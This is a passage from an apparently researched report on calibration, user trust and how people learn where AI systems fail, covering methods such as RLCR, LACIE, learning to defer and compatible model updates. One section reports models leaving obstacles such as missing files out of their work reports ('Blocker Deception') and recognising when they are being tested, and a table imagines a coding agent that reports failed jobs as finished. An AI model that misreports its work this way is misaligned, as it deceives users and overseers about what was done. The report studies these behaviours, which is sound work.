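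| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary training, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary training, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
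| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was also 0.37, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC. We would expect both results from a model that claimed to be certain every time. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

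The results for the probe and the answer probability show that a method can do well on calibration or discrimination but poorly on the other. The probe was fairly well calibrated on HotpotQA but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The answer probability separated them better than any other method in the table, though it was much too high on average.

Even RLCR's confidence was only moderately informative about individual answers. The model got 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions right, and a user who assigned that probability to every answer would have a Brier score of 0.235. A user who adopted the model's stated confidence in each answer would score 0.21, only a little better, even though that confidence was nearly perfectly calibrated.

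On unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this error is often high, and that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. When they trained on mathematics instead, RLCR and the classifier had the same calibration error on mathematics questions (0.10), but the classifier was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (AUC of 0.78 against 0.67). Fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before RLCR also raised its AUC to 0.78, but that model's accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

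The RLCR model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. When the researchers had it skip this analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 from ordinary training, and its responses were less than half as long. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, not the extra writing. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on a similar reward and also uses the confidence a model states in its reasoning.

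### Obstacles missing from reports

A model can have the information a user needs and leave it out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

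These omissions differ from ordinary overconfidence because the model had already encountered the obstacle. Better estimates of its chance of success would not make it mention the missing file in its report. RLCR wouldn't necessarily help either, since its reward depends only on the answer and the confidence stated with it. Developers would have to ask the model for the probability that it did the whole job as requested, and check during training whether it had.

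Insincere reports also make it harder for users to learn the competence boundary. Suppose an agent attempts 20 jobs, gets stuck on 6 and reports all 20 as finished. A user who believes the reports will conclude that the agent can do all such jobs, when it managed only 70% of them. They also won't know which jobs failed, so they can't work out what the 6 had in common.

The test results may understate the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores on OpenAI's other alignment tests as a sign of decline. His argument is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how often the models leave out obstacles in ordinary use.

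### What people think models know

Even when a model's internal probabilities are informative, the text it writes may not convey them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the estimates of people who read a model's answers. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

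GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an earlier Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The researchers measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers measured its confidence by asking it whether its own answer was true or false and reading the probability it gave to "true". Participants never saw these probabilities.

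In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 participants read explanations that the researchers had varied. The models had to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence, and to explain at length, briefly or not at all. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34.

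| | ECE, GPT-3.5 | ECE, PaLM2 | ECE, GPT-4o | AUC, GPT-3.5 | AUC, PaLM2 | AUC, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People reading default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People reading wording that matched the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With the default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions that the models were unsure about, so GPT-4o got 63% right, compared with 85% in the larger sample they drew from. But this doesn't explain why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' internal confidence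 separated them much better on the same questions.

Participants were least confident after "not sure", more confident after "somewhat sure", and most confident after "sure". But they were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, though the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

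Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the default text sounded surer than the internal probabilities warranted. People who rate answers during training may prefer long, detailed explanations, so training would make models write more of them. Or, once a model has committed to an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. The study did not test either explanation. The training method LACIE addresses the problem by rewarding a model according to the confidence that a listener infers from its answer.

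The bottom row of the table is a simulation, because nobody in the study used a model that chose its wording by its confidence. The researchers kept only the ratings from the second experiment for which the wording fitted the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" fitted if that confidence was at most 65%, and "sure" fitted if it was above 75%. They chose these cut-offs to get the best results from the same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, people still did better (ECE 0.20, AUC 0.65) than with the default explanations.

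Better judgement of the answers did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they agreed with the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not raise their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' threshold explains why, since a person whose own accuracy a is 33% does better to accept even an answer with a 40% chance of being right. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who has a better way to find the right one, such as a reference book or an expert colleague.

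### Decisions before there is an answer

A confidence estimate that comes with an answer can't help a person decide whether to ask. Before a chatbot has stated any confidence, someone with chest pain has to decide whether to ask it about the symptoms or call an ambulance. A firm deciding whether to keep its translators has to judge how well a model will translate next year's documents. And a user who believes a model can't read handwriting won't send it an old family letter, so they won't see the 97% confidence it would have reported for its transcription.

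A developer could have the model estimate its chances of success before it starts a task, which might save the user time. The user would still have to ask about each task, unless the model could also describe its limits in general terms. Past estimates can help with new tasks if they follow a pattern. For example, a user who keeps seeing 30% confidence on questions about obscure events will soon stop asking them, even without finding out which answers were wrong. Honesty about uncertainty makes the boundary of the model's reliability easier to learn in this case, but only because that boundary is simple enough to learn from a few examples.

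A defender of confidence scores could reply that users don't need to know in advance where a system can be trusted. If asking takes a few seconds and the scores are accurate, they can ask about everything and discard the doubtful answers. A lawyer could easily look up filing deadlines this way, because an answer has no effect until she acts on it, and she can check the doubtful ones in the statute book first.

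The strength of this reply depends mainly on what it costs to ask. Suppose a model gets 60% of tasks right and its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. Let c be the cost of asking, including any wait and any fee, in the same units as the payoffs above. A user who asks about everything, keeps the right answers and does the other tasks alone averages

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 − c = 0.8 − c.

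A user who knows the boundary asks about only the 60% of tasks that the model can do, and averages 0.8 − 0.6c.

| Cost of asking (c) | Ask about everything | Know the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Knowing the boundary is worth almost nothing for a quick question. When the effort of trying a task, c, is 0.3, as it might be for an agent that works for hours and needs supervision, asking the model about everything is no better than working without it. In general, knowing the boundary saves c(1 − a) per task, where a is now the model's accuracy, so it helps most when tasks take a lot of effort to try and the model often fails.

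The calculation assumes that a failed attempt causes no loss beyond c. This is reasonable for a draft the user can delete, but not for an agent that sends emails or changes a database before anyone reads its stated confidence. The calculation also assumes perfect discrimination, which neither RLCR nor any of the methods Damani and colleagues compared it with came close to.

### Honest or not, legible or not

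A system can also be legible without reporting anything about itself. The arithmetic-only model in Vafa and colleagues' example never states its confidence, but its user knows exactly which questions to give it. Honesty and legibility can therefore occur in any combination.

| | Legible | Not legible |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | A translation program works well in the six languages on its menu and badly in all others. If someone pastes in a seventh, it states low confidence. | A tax assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but its doubtful answers are scattered across topics in no pattern that a user could learn. |
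| **Not honest** | A chat assistant words every answer as certain, although its internal confidence is low for anything that happened after its training data ended. Users soon learn not to ask it about recent news. | A coding agent reports every job as finished and leaves out the missing files that stopped it. The jobs it fails look just like the ones it completes. |

Which of the two mixed cases is better depends on the work. For quick questions, the tax assistant may be enough. The chat assistant's users can plan ahead because they know which questions not to ask it, but they are more at risk when the developer releases a new version. If an update made it worse at geography, for example, it would sound as certain as before, and its users would keep trusting it there until they caught its mistakes. The tax assistant's users would have nothing to relearn after an update that changed where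 it makes errors but kept its confidence accurate.

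## Training that changes where a model succeeds and fails

Accurate confidence figures help a user decide which answers to doubt, but they don't change which questions the model gets wrong. Developers can also try to change that through training. A tax assistant's mistakes would do less harm if they were on questions its users already answer themselves. Bansal and colleagues tried something like this by training classifiers directly on their accept-or-check payoffs.

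### Training for the team's payoff

Training adjusts a model to minimize a quantity called the loss. For classifiers, developers usually choose the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of h, the probability the classifier gives to the true label. Every example counts towards the log-loss, including those on which a user would ignore the classifier's advice. Bansal and colleagues replaced it with minus the expected utility of the person and classifier together. They calculated the utility of each example from the accept-or-check payoffs, using h as an estimate of the chance that the recommendation is correct. With the usual values (a = 1, λ = 0.5, β = 1), the user accepts recommendations made with at least 75% confidence, so a choice between two labels gives three cases.

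| Probability given to the true label | What the user does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | Accepts a wrong recommendation | 2h − 1, between −1 and −0.5 |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Does the task alone | 0.5 |
| 0.75 or more | Accepts a right recommendation | 2h − 1, between 0.5 and 1 |

In the first attempts, the classifier learned nothing because of the middle row. Training works by small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A classifier with random initial parameters has low confidence on almost every example, so nearly all of them fall in the middle row, where a small change in h doesn't affect the utility. The loss is flat there, so small steps don't lower it. Bansal and colleagues got around this by first training each classifier on the log-loss until it stopped improving, then switching to the new loss. By then, the classifier was confident about enough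 examples for small changes in h to affect the utility.

A classifier trained this way can be more useful despite being less accurate. In the paper's illustration, the most accurate classifier is unsure about one cluster of cases, so the user has to do them all by hand. A second classifier is confident and right about that cluster but gets another cluster wrong, and the user and classifier do better as a team. Errors on cases where the classifier is unsure don't hurt the team's results, because the user does those cases anyway.

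Bansal and colleagues tested the method on two artificial and four real datasets, using both a linear model, which adds up weighted features, and a small neural network. The table shows five of the twelve combinations of dataset and classifier. Realised utility is the average payoff a simulated user would actually collect.

| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
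|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, artificial clusters | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Neural network, artificial "moons" | 100% → 100% | 0.944 → 0.993 | 0.989 → 0.995 |
| Linear, deaths in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Linear, credit risk | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Linear, reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

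(For the first row, the paper's text gives a final expected utility of 0.606, but three of its tables give a rise of 0.102, which makes 0.626.)

Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve combinations. The gains were mostly larger when the simulated user was less skilled. On the artificial clusters, the linear model's gain grew from 0.102 to 0.324 when the user was right only 80% of the time, since such a user benefits more from good advice. The gain disappeared when the penalty for a mistake was five times the reward for a correct answer, because the user then did the work alone.

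### Why the realised payoff often fell

Realised utility fell in nine of the twelve combinations. In four of those nine, which were both kinds of classifier on the credit-risk and reoffending data, it ended at exactly 0.500, the utility a user gets by ignoring the system. Bansal and colleagues report that the credit-risk classifier had learned to assign low confidence to every prediction.

Training could make a classifier unsure about cases where its advice would help the user, because the loss undervalues advice given with less than full confidence. A right recommendation made with 80% confidence is worth 1 to the user but counts as only 0.6 in the loss. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of a group of loan applicants and gives its confidence as 80%. A user who accepts its advice gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, but the same advice counts as only 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the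 loss. That is less than the 0.5 for being unsure, so training makes the classifier unsure about these applicants, and the user has to handle cases that were worth delegating. In general, calibrated advice with confidence q counts as (2q − 1)² in the loss, which exceeds 0.5 only when q is above about 85%, although the user would benefit from any advice with q above 75%.

A flexible enough classifier could avoid the problem by falsely reporting 100% confidence for the whole group, which has a value of 0.6 under the loss. The Brier score in RLCR doesn't have this fault, because reporting the true probability gives the best expected reward. Bansal and colleagues say that maximising expected utility requires calibrated probabilities, but their formula favours overconfidence within the range where the user accepts advice.

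They attribute this to a mismatch between the loss and the measure they cared about. To check that training had not just got stuck, they cut each dataset down to two features and exhaustively searched the possible linear classifiers. Searching for the highest expected utility raised it on all six datasets, but realised utility still fell on five. When they searched for the highest realised utility instead, it rose on four of the six. Ordinary training can't easily optimise realised utility, because a small change in confidence usually changes none of the user's decisions and so leaves realised utility unchanged.

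All the users in these experiments were simulated, perfectly rational and guided only by the classifier's confidence, so the method didn't train the classifier to fail where a person would expect it to. Bansal and colleagues sketch a version that would, by replacing the confidence threshold with the user's own beliefs about where the system fails. The classifier's accuracy would then count only on tasks where people rely on it. Bansal and colleagues did not test this version, and they warn that its loss function would probably be harder to optimise.

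### Agreement and misplaced trust

Later work uses more realistic models of the user. In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) train a model to work with a simulated person who accepts its advice only when their own confidence is below a threshold. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) add trust to this rule. Their simulated people base their trust on how often the AI agrees with them when they feel sure. If it disagrees on 20% of those cases, they take its advice on 80% of the cases where they feel unsure.

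The task was to sort photographs into five everyday objects, such as parachutes and petrol pumps, and five breeds of dog. People are usually sure about the objects and unsure about the breeds. The researchers simulated people's decisions from 4,644 real judgements of 500 images.

| How the researchers trained the AI | AI alone | Person and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | 69.9% | 69.1% |
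| To agree with people where they are sure | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| To be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| To maximise the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, showing the more confident one's answer | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The simulated people scored 65.1% by themselves, so the AI trained to agree with them lowered their score. Its successes on parachutes led them to trust it, and they then followed its advice on dogs, where it was poor. Training had produced a model whose successes misled people about its abilities. The AI trained for the team lost about five points of its own accuracy, while the team's accuracy rose by less than two points.

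The pair of models did best, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Amin and colleagues stopped training the models early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for people to contribute. A single model trained to 82.6% accuracy might have helped as much. Also, one model in the pair is trained to copy people's confident judgements, including the wrong ones, and the other is trained for the cases where people need help. A real user might eventually notice that the pair's agreement on easy photographs was weak evidence of being right.

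### Errors where people expect them

Developers could use an expectation that most people share, that hard tasks go wrong more often than easy ones, instead of modelling each user's decisions. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding difficulty concordance, the extent to which a model's errors fall on harder tasks, to the loss, and penalising wrong answers that people mistake for right ones. The first suggestion is plausible given their explanation for errors on easy questions, which is that developers tend to add more difficult material as they enlarge the training data, and benchmarks reward getting more questions right, whether or not the easy ones are among them.

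The following loss is only an illustration of how this could work. Let dᵢ be the share of people expected to fail task i, and let pᵢ be the model's chance of doing it correctly. Then training could minimise

L = −(average of pᵢ) + γ × (average of max(0, pⱼ − pᵢ) over all pairs with dᵢ < dⱼ).

The first part rewards accuracy. The second penalizes the model whenever it does better on the harder task in a pair, and γ (gamma) sets the weight of this penalty.

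Suppose a model succeeds at an easy task 70% of the time and a hard one 90% of the time. The penalty is 0.2γ. Training can remove the penalty by raising the easy task to 90% or by lowering the hard one to 70%. Each point lost on the hard task lowers average accuracy by half a point and the penalty by γ points. So if γ is above 0.5, training rewards the model for getting worse at the hard task. Below 0.5, the penalty only shifts effort towards the easy one. The same limit holds for any number of tasks, provided no two are equally hard.

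Developers would need a value of dᵢ for every training task, and Zhou and colleagues call for a collective effort to gather larger datasets of what people find difficult. Asking a language model to estimate these values would be cheaper, but *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) suggests this would not work well. Larger models were no better at predicting what students find hard, and the models agreed with one another more than with people. Questions that people found difficult were often trivial for the models.

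Models can also fail where most people succeed. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that about 83% of people found the word "loll" in its word puzzles, while the models missed it 98% of the time.

Question difficulty may also become less useful for predicting errors as models improve. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models' error rates with those of people nationwide on the same questions. If difficulty affected both equally, a model's error rate would rise by one percentage point for each one-point rise in the human error rate. With extra reasoning, the rise for a small model went from 0.44 points to 0.88, while the rise for the leading models fell to less than 0.4. The leading models made fewer errors than people at every level of difficulty, but a question's difficulty was a weaker guide to where their remaining errors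 were.

These papers measure concordance but do not train for it. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a language model on a concordance loss, so its effects on accuracy and on people's predictions are unknown.

### Refusing a recognisable kind of task

A model can also keep users away from its weak areas by refusing to work in them. A reject option allows a classifier to return no answer, usually when its confidence is below a fixed threshold. Learning to defer goes further by taking account of the person who will do the task instead. In outline, training minimises

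Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × (model's loss on task i) + sᵢ × (person's loss on task i + cost of their time)],

where sᵢ is 1 if the model hands task i to the person and 0 if it answers.

Suppose a model is 80% sure about a hospital scan. If it has a reject option that applies below 75% confidence, it answers. A model that has learned to defer may instead pass the scan to a radiologist who is right about 95% of such scans. It may also answer a different scan on which it is only 60% sure, because the radiologist would do no better than chance on that one. Learning to defer can also change what the model is good at, because its loss doesn't count on the tasks it hands over and training can concentrate on the rest.

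Bansal and colleagues' method lets the user decide when to take over, whereas a deferring system makes that decision itself. They point out that people may still form beliefs about when such a system can be trusted. Neither reject options nor learning to defer makes the refusals follow a pattern that people could learn. The closest evidence comes from the Marvin game in *Beyond Accuracy*, where players learned simple rules about Marvin's errors but struggled when it also made mistakes outside the rule. If refusals work the same way, a model should refuse one simple category every time and rarely refuse anything else. Refusals may be easier to learn from than errors, since a user notices every refusal but can miss a wrong answer. However, the researchers tested only errors, and they told players the result after every round.

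People may also think a refusal covers less or more than it does. Someone whose assistant declines to give a dose of ibuprofen might conclude that it won't discuss that drug, or that it can't help with any medical question. A refusal that names the whole category of requests it covers could prevent both mistakes.

People also have to be able to see the category. Bansal and colleagues note that an AI may distinguish between cases that look identical to the user. If a model refused scans with a certain pattern of faint noise, it would be following a strict rule, but its refusals would seem random to a radiologist who couldn't see the noise.

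Refusing a whole category of questions means losing some right answers. Suppose a legal assistant is right 90% of the time on half the questions about foreign law and 30% of the time on the other half, and can tell which half a question belongs to. If it refuses only the weaker half, a user with the usual payoffs accepts its other answers, does the refused questions alone, and averages (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65, minus a deduction for the time and effort of asking. If it refuses all foreign law, a user who knows this does the work alone and averages 0.5, without having to ask. Refusing the whole category is therefore better only when the deduction exceeds 0.15, as it might with an agent that needs hours of supervision.

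Developers can limit the loss of right answers when they add refusals to a finished model. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes ReFrain, which leaves the model's answers as they are and adds a veto that can replace any of them with a refusal. The researchers use held-out images to set the veto's threshold, limiting how many originally correct answers it blocks. Within that limit, they try to refuse as many unanswerable questions as possible. This controls how many right answers users lose, but not whether the refusals form a group that users can recognise.

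### Updates that break what users have learned

ReFrain borrows its measure from research on model updates, where a negative flip is an answer that was right before an update and wrong after it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so her decisions may get worse even though the model is more accurate overall.

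The researchers tested this on people, using 150 rounds of the Marvin game. Halfway through, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update was compatible with what they had learned. For example, Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares and was now wrong only about small ones. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had judged correctly. Players with the compatible update earned more than they would have without an update. Those with the incompatible update earned less, even though Marvin had become more accurate, because they had to learn its errors again.

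The paper measures compatibility as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. Ordinary training does not preserve those answers. When the researchers trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, the second performed better in every case but kept only 40% to 76% of the first one's right answers. The lowest figure was for a linear model predicting deaths in hospital.

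Their remedy is to add a penalty for new errors:

new loss = L + μD,

where L is the ordinary loss and D equals L on examples that the old model got right and 0 on all others. The weight μ (mu) sets the importance of compatibility. With μ = 1, an example that the old model got right counts twice as much as one it got wrong. Developers could make updates considerably more compatible before performance suffered much, but further increases cost more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, partly because it copied the old model's mistakes.

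The researchers set Marvin's errors by hand, so the players never used a classifier trained with this penalty. The study supports making updates compatible, but the evidence for the penalty comes only from datasets. The penalty also protects every right answer equally, although a user loses little when the new model fails on a task they never trusted the old one with. A developer with many users can't easily track which tasks each of them trusts the model with. Even a perfectly compatible update leaves users unaware of anything the model has newly learned to do, so they may keep doing that work themselves.

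### Right answers lost in language-model updates

Language models also lose right answers when developers update them. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) compared versions of several small open models after training them for the same tasks. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2, accuracy on a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%. But on 10.3% of all the questions, the new model was wrong where the old one had been right. It made up for these errors with a slightly larger number of new right answers.

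The size of the loss can depend on how the user words the request. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 got 4.8% of the judgements that Gemini 2.5 Flash had made correctly wrong with one prompt, and 11.5% with a prompt that asked the model to work through a list of criteria.

Updates can also disrupt behavior that users rely on but had no reason to ask for, since the model already did it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how well models met particular requirements when the prompt stated them and when it did not, and found that performance got worse in 22.9% of cases after an update. Large drops were almost twice as common when the prompt did not state the requirement. GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim between two versions released less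 than three months apart.

Echterhoff and colleagues reduce negative flips with a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of the new model. For each token in the training text, they train the model to match the ordinary new model's probabilities if the model in training predicts the token correctly, and the old model's probabilities otherwise.

| Update and test | Accuracy: old, new, new with adapter | Negative flips: new, new with adapter |
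|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, continuing a passage | 72.7%, 72.9%, 79.5% | 10.3%, 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, continuing a passage | 69.8%, 78.0%, 77.9% | 3.1%, 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, school mathematics | 30.0%, 48.2%, 50.7% | 5.9%, 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 3.4%, 30.0%, 27.0% | 2.0%, 2.0% |

The first row shows the largest reduction in negative flips, about 40%. Part of it comes from general improvement, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to get a question wrong that the old model got right. The adapter cut Llama 2's errors by about a quarter. If negative flips had fallen in the same proportion, they would have dropped to 7.8%, so general improvement can account for a little over half of the reduction. The adapter helped least where the two versions differed most in accuracy. In the last row, it lowered accuracy by three points and prevented almost no negative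 flips, because the old model was right only 3.4% of the time and so had few correct answers to preserve.

Echterhoff and colleagues also prefer that the new model repeat an old mistake it can't correct rather than make a different one, because users may have learned to cope with the old one. On the passage test, the adapter reduced changes from one mistake to another for the Llama models.

Another approach is to keep the old model available and send it the questions that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for ways to identify those questions. In one example, the old version of a model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version named the howler monkey. The questions that only the new version got wrong were not just the hardest ones for the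 old version, so a user could not have predicted them from that difficulty.

Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the old and new versions gave the same text helped more often. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several comparisons rarely improved on the best one. A developer would therefore have to test the warning signs again for each release and pay to keep both models running.

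Neither Echterhoff and colleagues nor Sheng and Lu tested their methods on people. The evidence that users benefit from compatible updates still comes mainly from the Marvin game, where players had only a few visible features to learn. Someone who uses a chat assistant for many kinds of work might never have learned to expect most of the right answers that an update preserves.

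## Training a model to describe its own limits to a listener

Developers can also leave a model's abilities much as they are and train what it tells people about them. A tax assistant that often gets foreign pensions wrong could learn to warn people who ask about them. During training, its developer could score the warning by measuring how a listener reacts to it or by checking whether it correctly predicts what the model then does.

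### Training on a listener's reaction

Calibration rewards such as RLCR score the number a model states. But an answer can sound certain without containing any number, and Steyvers and colleagues found that readers respond to wording and length. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on the impression their answers make. They built the training data in five steps:

1. A "speaker" model writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, with instructions to express its confidence in words.
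2. A program marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The program replaces the answer itself with a placeholder, so that only the surrounding text shows how sure the speaker was.
4. A "listener" model reads that text and gives a probability of accepting the answer. A probability above 0.66, the median in the training data, counts as acceptance.
5. The researchers compare the responses to each question in pairs and fine-tune the speaker to make the better one in each pair more likely.

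The third step was necessary because the listener found it hard to follow an instruction to ignore what it already knew. The comparisons in the fifth step use this ranking:

| Rank | Answer | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| Joint best | Right | Accepts |
| Joint best | Wrong | Rejects |
| Third | Right | Rejects |
| Worst | Wrong | Accepts |

Because of the tie at the top of its ranking, LACIE can train the speaker towards a wrong answer. This happens when the speaker gives two hesitant answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and the listener rejects both. Under RLCR, a right answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that LACIE's ranking favours calibration over correctness, though the trained models were generally about as accurate as before on the questions they still answered.

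The table shows results for two of the three base models they trained, tested on 1,000 new trivia questions with the simulated listener. The AUC is calculated from the listener's probabilities of accepting an answer.

| Model and training | AUC | Accepted answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 0.54 | 56% | 76% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B, trained only for correctness | 0.58 | 63% | 52% | 9% |
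| Mistral 7B, LACIE | 0.74 | 69% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B, original | 0.53 | 58% | 30% | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B, trained only for correctness | 0.65 | 78% | 35% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B, LACIE | 0.80 | 84% | 40% | 33% |

Training for correctness alone helped the listener less, so much of the improvement came from taking the listener into account. The LACIE models also answered "I don't know" far more often, although no training example had done so. The original model was much less accurate on the questions they declined, so declining mostly made sense, but they also lost some correct answers. For example, the original Mistral model correctly named "Upside Down" when asked which number-one single came from a Diana Ross album, while the trained model answered that it wasn't familiar with her work.

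### People as listeners

The simulated listener in that test was the one the models had trained with, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tried the answers on people. Five annotators played a trivia game in which the answers supposedly came from a teammate. They accepted or rejected the answers that the original Mistral model and the LACIE version gave to 100 questions. The researchers left out the questions whose answers an annotator already knew.

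| | Original model | LACIE model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong or missing answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

The annotators accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. Some of the drop may come from replies of "I don't know", which contain no answer to accept. The study used only five annotators and one small model, too few to estimate the size of the effect for the public. Still, it is direct evidence that training against a simulated listener can help human listeners.

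LACIE resembles Dragan and Srinivasa's motion planner, since both search for behaviour that leads a modelled observer to the right conclusion. The planner's observer is a formula, while LACIE's is a language model, which can react to tone, detail or an invented backstory even though nobody listed these cues. Like the planner, LACIE produced exaggeration that nobody had programmed. When the LACIE model was asked in which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered "December", gave its confidence as 100%, and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this manner annoying.

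An onlooker who has worked out a robot's goal knows where its motion will end, but LACIE's listener concludes only that one answer is probably right. The researchers never asked the annotators to predict how the model would do on the next question.

### Matching a description to behaviour

A model's description of how it handles a whole class of requests could help people with questions they haven't asked yet. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains models so that such descriptions agree with what the models do. A model explains how it handles a kind of request, such as requests that involve discrimination, and separately responds to a request of that kind. It doesn't see either text while writing the other. Reinforcement learning then raises the average of a consistency score, which is high if the explanation correctly predicts the response.

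Training can raise the score in two ways. Explanation training holds a response fixed, has the model write several explanations and rewards those that best fit the response. Behaviour training holds an explanation fixed and rewards the responses that fit it. Suppose a model's explanation is that it refuses requests for discriminatory arguments, but it then writes one. Explanation training would weaken the claim, while behaviour training would make the model refuse. The researchers can also mix the two.

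They first tried explanation training on a problem where they could calculate the score exactly. They invented 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and fine-tuned a small Llama model to write out sequences of flips for each. They also taught it to state the probability for 50 of the coins. For the other 50 coins, the model learned to produce heads in roughly the right proportion but could not state that proportion.

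Pres and colleagues then used 40 of those 50 coins for consistency training. If the model writes h heads and t tails and states a probability p, the score is

φ = [h ln p + t ln(1 − p)] / (h + t).

If 70 of 100 flips land heads, stating a 0.5 probability of heads scores −0.69, 0.9 scores −0.76, and 0.7 scores −0.61, the highest possible score. The model always scores best by stating its own share of heads, so nobody has to supply the true probability.

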